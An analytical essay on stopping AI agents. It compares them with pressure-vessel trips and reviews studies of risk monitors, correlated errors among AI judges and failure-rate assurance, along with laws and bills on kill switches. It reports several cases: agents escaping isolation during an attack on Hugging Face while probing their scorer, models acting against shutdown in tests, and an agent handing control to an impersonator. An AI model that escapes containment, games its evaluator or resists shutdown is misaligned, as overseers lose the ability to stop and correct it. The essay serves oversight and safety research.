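A trip depends on six assumptions, and an AI agent can break any of them. Engineers can safely assume all six for the pressure vessel. Pressure bursts the vessel, so a pressure transmitter measures the danger directly. Closing the feed valve puts the vessel in a safe state. The control system and the trip mostly fail for separate reasons. Engineers know roughly how often each part fails. The pressure rises slowly enough for the valve to close in time. The gas does not react to being shut off.

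### Harm that builds up in acceptable steps

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and send it to the team. The agent searches the customer records, reads the emails, saves them to a working file and sends the summary and the raw customer data through an outside email service. A checker that looks at one action at a time would probably approve all four steps.

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tried to find a measurable variable for such sequences. Their monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. Fixed rules turn these three readings into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". An agent reaches "violated" if it has read sensitive data and makes an irreversible network request.

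The estimates of how likely an agent is to move from each level to every other level in one step come from 285 recorded runs. At the second level, "mild", 13% of steps led straight to a violation. Multiplying the table of probabilities by itself gives the risk over several steps. The risk of a violation within five steps of "mild" is 46%. The monitor uses a separate table for each type of task and intervenes when the risk passes a preset threshold.

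They then tested the monitor on 72 other runs, 38 of which ended in a violation:

| Monitor | Violations caught, out of 38 | False alarms, out of 34 safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk table | 36 | 4 |
| AI model judging each action alone | 20 | 13 |
| AI model shown the last three actions | 22 | 16 |

The risk table gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning, but task type alone predicts violations almost as well. Across all 357 runs, agents committed a violation in all 100 research and communication tasks and 80 of 100 data-handling tasks, but in only 6 of 157 technical tasks. Flagging every research, communication and data-handling task before it began, and no technical tasks, would have caught 97% of the violations, with false alarms on 12% of the safe runs. The monitor did no better on its test runs.

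The definition of a violation is also crude, because the rules detect that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data but not whether it removed the data first. Largely the same rules produced the monitor's readings and the verdicts used to score it, so the test doesn't show how well either matches real harm. The tasks were simulated, and nearly all the runs used a single model.

The running record is still useful without the prediction. A simple program can note that an agent has read customer data and then hold every outgoing message until a person has checked it. This works like an interlock, but it would cause many delays in communication tasks, where agents usually need to both read customer data and send messages.

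An agent's actions are a more reliable variable to monitor than what it writes. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes models that wrote a refusal to a malicious request but later began inspecting files or changing things. It attributes this to software that treats a refusal as ordinary text and lets the agent continue planning. A designer could instead treat the refusal as a trip and block the agent's tools until a person resets them.

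### Safe states that nobody has specified

Designers can write down the payment agent's safe state because the agent does only one job. A general agent's safe state depends on what it is doing when somebody stops it. If it is halfway through moving a database, for example, an immediate stop could leave two incomplete copies.

The law does little to help designers define a safe state for an AI agent. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system in a safe state, but Perez notes that such rules rarely specify what counts as one. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a controller that moves the agent into a restricted mode, which it may leave only when an accountable person authorises recovery. This is a reasonable outline, but Ahn has not built or tested it.

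Designers can often create a safe state by making the work reversible. If the agent works on a copy of the database and staff put the copy into use only when the work is complete, they can stop the agent at any moment and discard the copy. Discarding the copy doesn't help once the agent has sent information outside the organization. Bloomfield and Rushby give the loss of secrets as an example of irrecoverable harm, so a trip has to stop the agent before it sends secret information.

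### Monitors that share the agent's mistakes

If one AI model monitors another, both may make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

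Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If p is the error rate of each model and ρ the correlation, the chance that a second model is wrong when the first is wrong is:

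p + ρ(1 − p)

With p at 0.08 and ρ at 0.56, this comes to about 60%. The earlier calculation for pressure transmitters assumed that 5% of failures were common to all of them. If agent monitors behaved like these judges, adding a second would reduce missed dangers from 8% to about 4.8%, whereas an independent second monitor would reduce them to 0.6%.

Using models from different companies is therefore a weak form of diversity. Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between leading models and smaller ones whose developers publish the weights, but the smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time. On one set of questions, a majority vote of the three leading models was correct 93.3% of the time, against 91.5% for a mixed group of 11 models. On another set, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68%. These models judged answers rather than an agent's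 actions, so the figures are only a rough guide to how monitors would behave.

Using a different kind of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares how language models and Jev, a specialised decision model, grade work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. The cause is unclear but may include conventions missing from the criteria.

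An agent's check of its own work can also be biased. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that a model misses risky actions more often when it judges them in the conversation where it has just produced them. Presenting the action in a new conversation reduces this bias, but the model still has the same blind spots.

An ordinary program that compares a payment with a limit avoids most of these shared errors if its instructions are right. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) revisits the experiment with 27 versions of one program, using coding agents in 69 combinations of software, model and programming language. Most of the errors came from weaknesses in the specification. A company that gives several agents the same vague description of its limits may therefore get several checkers with the same gap.

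### Failure rates that testing cannot establish

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can yet give a credible failure rate for a critical system that depends on machine learning. An assessment has to establish how safe a system is and how confident people can be in that judgment. For conventional software, much of the confidence comes from understanding how the program works. Nobody understands a large AI model that well, so developers test it from the outside, with random trials and red-teaming (trying to make the model misbehave). Bloomfield and Rushby write that these methods "deliver very low confidence".

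In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) don't think greater effort with the same methods will be enough, because critical systems need failure rates orders of magnitude lower than everyday systems do. They add that language models have "huge numbers of individually rare defects". Retraining removes some of these defects and leaves others that testers have not found.

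Their remedy, much like runtime assurance, treats the AI as an untrusted component and puts a simple guard outside it. The guard doesn't have to model how the AI reaches its decisions, just as reactor protection uses a few measurements of pressure, temperature and flow without modelling every detail of the core. They want engineers and regulators to concentrate on the complete application instead of trying to make the model itself trustworthy.

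This is convincing where a guard can recognise a bad action. For general agents, Bloomfield and Rushby admit that correctness is hard to specify or check, so the guard may need to use AI too. They say this AI should be different from the system it monitors and "demonstrably more reliable". Making it different enough is difficult because AI systems can share errors, and showing that it is more reliable raises the original problem of measuring an AI system's reliability. For example, the SafetyDrift monitor missed two of 38 violations, so its true miss rate could be between about 1% and 17%. That result can't show that the monitor meets even the lowest safety integrity level, which allows no more than 10%.

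Developers could narrow that range by running thousands of simulated cases, but the result would no longer be valid whenever somebody changed the model. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers often test monitors on fixed examples rather than on the monitors' own actions, which makes the monitors look more reliable than they are. Attackers also look for cases that testers left out.

### Seconds for the agent, minutes for a person

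An early warning is useful only if someone can act on it. If an agent took five seconds per step, the SafetyDrift monitor's average warning of 3.7 steps would last less than 20 seconds. A trained pilot can obey "Climb, climb" within five seconds, but a person supervising an agent must first find out what the agent has been doing.

The problem is much worse with many agents. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to an investigation that Perez cites. Reading them at a rate of one every ten seconds would take a person nearly five working weeks.

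Of the six assumptions, this one is usually the easiest to restore, because most software agents can wait. A gateway can hold an email for an hour. Dhodapkar and Pishori report that their monitor's check takes less than a millionth of a second, and an AI model's check about 0.6 seconds. Either check can finish before the action goes ahead, and the person then has as long as the task allows.

Having an agent wait for human review relieves the shortage of time but makes spurious trips a problem. At the monitor's false alarm rate of 12%, a company that runs 1,000 harmless tasks a day would have to review about 120 of them unnecessarily, which would take ten hours at five minutes each. Waiting is also unsafe for some agents, such as one controlling machinery or defending a network during an attack. These agents need an automatic fallback that can take over at once.

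### A process that may react to being stopped

An agent pursuing a goal may have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not finish its task once off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine sent to fetch coffee, which would fail if switched off on the way. Language models have acted against shutdown in some tests, though the artificial settings limit what this shows about agents in ordinary use.

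If an agent reacted to its trip, the other assumptions would also become less reliable. For instance, it might behave differently during tests, so the failure rate measured in those tests would not apply in real use. The attack on the safety controllers in Saudi Arabia raised a similar problem, because an intruder does not cause failures at random.

But a stop does not have to depend on the agent's cooperation. The owner can cancel its credentials, cut its network connections or switch off the computers it runs on. This is the best reply to the worry about resistance, and it works if several things are true:

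- The agent cannot reach or change the controls that stop it.
- No copies or scheduled jobs continue elsewhere.
- Nobody restores the agent's access because the agent has persuaded them to.
- The people who notice the problem can find out which system to stop.

The Hugging Face attack shows how some of these conditions can fail. The agents escaped their isolation and were hard to trace. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its agents four days later. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to understand the program that was scoring them, so the incident is good evidence that isolation can fail, but not that the agents were trying to avoid shutdown.

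Bloomfield and Rushby say little about a system that might act against its guard, because in October 2025 they considered the threat from superintelligent AI remote. The agents that broke out nine months later did not need superintelligence to do so.

### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI system the primary goal of being shut down, an idea that others had also explored. The system would pursue its second goal, useful work, when it couldn't achieve the first. A system too weak to reach its off switch would do the work, while a dangerously capable one would switch itself off.

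The system would run inside two barriers, with an off switch between them. The inner barrier is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to get through it and reach the switch. The outer barrier is as strong as possible. For example, if developers are worried about unrestricted internet access, they could set up a web page that shuts the system down when it visits. A system that gained access to the web could then immediately achieve its main goal of being shut down.

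Conitzer compares this to a pressure safety valve, with capability in place of pressure. He sketches a proof that developers would never create a dangerous system if four assumptions held:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to get through the inner barrier.
2. Developers test a system between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
3. That system immediately gets out and presses the switch.
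4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

He calls these assumptions strong. The second fails if abilities jump from one model to the next. The fourth fails if developers respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner barrier, which is like raising a trip's setpoint because the trip keeps activating.

The third premise is the weakest. Gas physically lifts a relief valve, but an AI system would press the switch only if training had given it exactly the intended goal. Conitzer acknowledges that a trained system may appear to have the right goal during evaluation and behave differently elsewhere. A system with the goal of being shut down might also delay, or change the world to make its shutdown more certain. If developers could instil this goal reliably, they could probably also train a system to accept shutdown when people ask for it.

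Conitzer's proposal would still have one advantage over a system that merely accepts shutdown, because it doesn't rely on people to recognise the danger and act. He presents it as an addition to other safeguards, and it seems worth studying as one. He reports no test of it, and the experiment he cites on shutdown avoidance involved game-playing agents.

### Narrow agents and general ones

Bloomfield and Rushby place AI systems on a range, from a self-driving car with plenty of conventional engineering around its AI to a language model that can do almost any task at a computer. The payment agent is close to the narrow end, and its designers can make most of the assumptions hold:

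| Assumption | Narrow payment agent | General office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable variable | Payment totals and new accounts | Different for each kind of harm |
| Known safe state | No new payments, and unpaid ones on hold | Depends on the task in progress |
| Independent failures | An ordinary program does the checking | The monitor often needs AI too |
| Known failure rate | Staff can test the limits with dummy invoices | Tests cover a small share of possible tasks |
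| Enough time | Most payments can wait | Some tasks can't wait, and reviews pile up |
| Indifference to being stopped | Not guaranteed, but the agent can reach very little | Not guaranteed, and the agent can reach much more |

"Narrow" here refers only to what the agent can do. The payment company might use the same model that runs a general agent, so its designers cannot assume the model is indifferent to being stopped. But they can keep the signing key and the bank account's limits out of the model's reach, so that its attitude to being stopped matters less.

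A company can also restrict a general agent to one narrow task at a time. A programming agent, for example, could work on a copy of the code with no network connection, and a person could review the changes before anyone uses them. This is harder when the job needs broad access. An assistant that reads a manager's email, negotiates with suppliers and spends money can harm the company by agreeing to a bad contract, and no limit on payments per hour would detect that.

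## Who may stop an AI agent, and who may restart it?

Usually, several companies can each stop part of an AI agent, but none can stop all of it. Few laws give anyone the power to order a stop, and none of the forty laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined in 2026 settles who may authorise a restart. A reactor is simpler because one owner controls all the equipment. Any licensed operator at the controls can trip it, and after a review the plant's management decides whether to restart it.

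### Who controls which part

An agent's model can only ask for a payment, while an ordinary program holds the account's credentials and makes it. The two usually run on different firms' servers, and Perez lists six places where someone could intervene:

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a stop there leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's developer | Instructions the model has already issued |
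| Connections to tools and accounts | The company using the agent | A program that may retry or find another route |
| The server running the program | That company or its cloud provider | A program that can start again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The developer | A program with requests already under way |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls cover only who acquires them |
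| The electricity supply | The utility or data centre | Effects on other systems, and possibly damaged logs |

Suppose the payment company rents its model from a developer and runs the agent's program on a cloud provider's servers. A supplier who has received the same payment twice may be the first to notice a fault, but can't stop the agent. The developer can cut off the company's access to the model, but it has no delivery records and can't tell a duplicate payment from a genuine one. The finance manager can close the payment gateway, which is enough here because the agent has no other way to move money. But a general office agent may use email, file storage and a dozen outside services, each with its own controls.

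Companies also buy software with a built-in agent. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should control the kill switch.

### What stopped 241 harmful systems, and what didn't stop 972

Perez asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a dangerous technology: what can people stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies the stop, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. For the pressure vessel, the gas feed can be stopped, either the trip or an operator may stop it, a reading of 14 bar justifies the stop, and the knowledge that counts is that of the engineers who chose the setpoint. The plant's owner settles all this before the plant runs. With an AI agent, the answers depend on different companies, and often nobody has settled them.

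To see what happens in practice, Perez studied 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified every report. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the case is still among the 972.

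Of the 241 systems that were stopped, companies withdrew 76, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. Only 32 were stopped by built-in technical means, the nearest equivalent of a trip.

Perez then looked at what could have stopped the other 972. In 340 cases, someone had the means but didn't use them. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible, but either the legal authority to require it or the technology to carry it out was missing.

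| Incidents | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| All 632 | 506 | 126 |
| Economic, societal or informational harm | 493 | 75 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agentic systems, whatever the harm | 5 | 30 |

So the usual gap for agentic systems was technical. But 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and six involved software agents, so the study offers little evidence about agents that do office work. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting a stop. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco.

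The finding that most harmful systems were not stopped is fairly robust. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, and among the 677 incidents they coded identically throughout, 83% had no stop. This share does not measure how often stops fail, because people seldom report harms that a stop prevented.

The split between missing authority and missing technology is less reliable. The two models agreed only 60% of the time on whether a stop had been possible, which gives a score of 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez resolved disagreements using rules he had fixed beforehand and his own judgment. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and changed five, which shows that both models can make the same mistake here too.

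One coding rule affects the results more than these disagreements do. Perez told the models to treat deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as cases of missing legal authority, and both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Leaving those 249 out would lower the share with missing authority from 80% to 67%, and counting them as technical gaps would lower it to 41%. Perez reports a milder test that reverses only the 78 cases where the rule settled a disagreement, and the share stays at 68% or higher. His conclusion that legal authority is usually missing therefore depends on treating deepfakes as mainly a legal problem. The opposite pattern for physical harm and agentic systems does not depend on that choice.

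### Seven binding rules out of forty

Only seven of the forty documents in Perez's survey contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it. They are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. The list doesn't cover every country, and some of the seven have little to do with emergencies. California's act, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the hidden label on AI-generated content.

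Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide for stopping a system that is running. Under the Korean law, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because so many agencies share the power and no dedicated organisation supports it. Vietnam's law divides responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the responsible agencies can also order a suspension.

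Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. A company using such a system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and must tell the regulator and either the provider or the distributor, but other customers can keep using the system. Regulators can order a provider to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but Perez points out that no public authority may use the stop procedure and that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

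The duty to act can also fall on the wrong company. A business that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its legal provider, even if the original developer still runs the model on its own servers.

The stop-button requirement does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The requirement would probably never cover an agent that pays suppliers, because the act's high-risk list concerns uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing.

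### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government used an export-control power to stop an AI model because no law had been written for that purpose. Anthropic had just released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Claude Fable 5 went on general release on 9 June, with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

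On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, it had 90 minutes to do so.

The government had the authority to restrict foreigners' access, but only Anthropic could carry out the order, and its controls could not cut off foreigners without also cutting off Americans.

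The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. The government pointed to a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding and never published the directive. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models could do comparable things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Outsiders could not judge who was right because each side held evidence that the other, or the public, could not examine.

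Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and the government validated it. By 26 June the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide. The sequence resembles a good post-trip review, but no one had written down beforehand what Anthropic had to prove or who would decide. Blocking one known bypass also doesn't show that there are no others.

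### Bills in Washington and Sacramento, and a refusal in London

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the US government a power specifically for stopping AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

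The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Operators would have to remain able to shut their systems down, and would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and defying an emergency order could cost an operator $20 million a day.

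The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would allow orders short of a complete stop. An order could limit users' access or computing power, disable a single capability, or require a move to a backup system or earlier version. The department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it.

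Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it would probably not have applied to that attack. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the attack began inside a test. It also covers only systems offered to third parties, and OpenAI had not released the model involved.

According to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track another proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, on 16 September, and Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name eight days later.

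California has reversed its position on requiring AI shutdown controls but has not yet changed its law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and every derivative they controlled. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order creating a panel of experts and told it to consider a kill switch, as The Indian Express (2026) reports. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the panel recommended in November that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to act, and that developers of large systems be required to show they can shut them down. It also recommended that companies report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Legislators could not propose bills based on these recommendations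 until they returned on 7 December.

In Britain, the idea took the form of amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. MPs tabled one in the spring that would have allowed regulations to give a minister last-resort power to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, during an emergency, according to A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*. Lord Clement-Jones later proposed his own kill switch. In mid-September, Hale (2026) reported the government's refusal in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, the government argued that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them abroad. That is a good argument against relying on such a power, but a weaker one against having it for a dangerous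 agent running in a British data centre.

### How broad should an emergency stop be?

A public authority's power to order a stop is useful when a company refuses to act, or when an agent depends on several companies and one won't cooperate. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a computer worm that spread from November 2008. Antivirus firms, domain registries and internet providers worked together to contain it, but a participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

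The strongest objection is that a broad shutdown also stops services that are working properly. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same model and one company's agent is out of control. Withdrawing the model would affect all 10,000, some of which may be hospitals or banks, while closing that company's account would affect only that company. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio tells ITPro that a shutdown without clear standards could itself cause disruption and economic harm. An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues in the TechRadar article that organisations should instead be able to revoke one agent's credentials without affecting anything else.

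A high-pressure trip closes one valve and leaves the rest of the refinery alone. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares emergency shutdowns for AI to safety instrumented systems and considers separately what a stop could look like at each layer of the technology. CSET's executive director, Helen Toner, warns in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that some AI systems may run on computers beyond American jurisdiction.

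But a narrow stop requires someone to know which agent to stop. OpenAI took four days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Until then, no official could have named the right account to close, and an order broad enough to be sure of stopping those agents would also have stopped many harmless ones.

Cutting the electricity to a data centre is the broadest way to stop an AI agent, but it may not work. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully do it fast enough. Backup power also kept data centres running in two recent cases when they lost their grid connection. The researchers think a court order is the realistic route if companies won't act voluntarily, and they criticise current proposals for focusing on who decides and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

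Perez proposes a power with more limits. An order would name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, keep disruption to other users small, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. It would also state the conditions for restarting and who certifies that the company has met them. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to be able to provide a minimum service without the AI. These limits answer most of the objection because they bound the government's action in much the same way as a trip is bounded. They would also have improved the Fable 5 order, which had no published reasons or restart conditions. They can't help officials find an unidentified agent, so the power would be most useful alongside good records of which agents are running and who owns them.

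A faster option is to let software decide when to stop an agent. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". For now, its staff have half an hour to check an alert. Automatic shutdown would move authority from whoever is on duty to whoever sets the limits, as in a nuclear plant, so it would be more important to record who may change those limits.

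### Rehearsing the stop

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, in which staff tell the agents to stop, then check that the agents can no longer reach any system and have stopped all activity. The article recommends giving agents no access to real systems until they pass, and suggests that buyers, especially in defence, require this. Staff must test the agents together, because the ones that attacked Hugging Face cooperated in ways that testing each one alone could have missed.

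The payment company could run such a drill with several agents and a batch of dummy invoices. Before ordering the agents to stop, staff would schedule one dummy payment for an hour after the order. After giving the order, they would try each agent's old credentials, check the bank's and cloud provider's records for new activity, and wait to see whether the scheduled payment went out. They would not accept an agent's message as evidence that it had stopped.

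Few organisations seem ready for this. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks, which ran the survey, sells data-security products, so some caution about the figure is warranted. Practice and publicity may also make people more ready to act, though the evidence here is a single case. After the fatal escalator accident near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the emergency buttons. Perez notes that when the same escalator trapped another person in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The first victim had waited more than 20 minutes.

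A drill should also include an order from someone with no right to give it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator's powers to a stranger, who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. The payment company can tolerate a false order to pause, because its suppliers can wait a day, but not a stranger taking control. It could therefore let any employee pause payments, as any refinery worker in California may refuse a dangerous task, and require the finance manager to prove their identity before restarting payments.

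The finance manager can confirm that staff have accounted for every payment, but can't tell whether the model still has a fault. Only the developer can test for that, but the developer loses money while the model is idle. Perez wants companies that use high-risk systems to have access to the developer's testing records, so they can at least check the evidence before they switch an agent back on.
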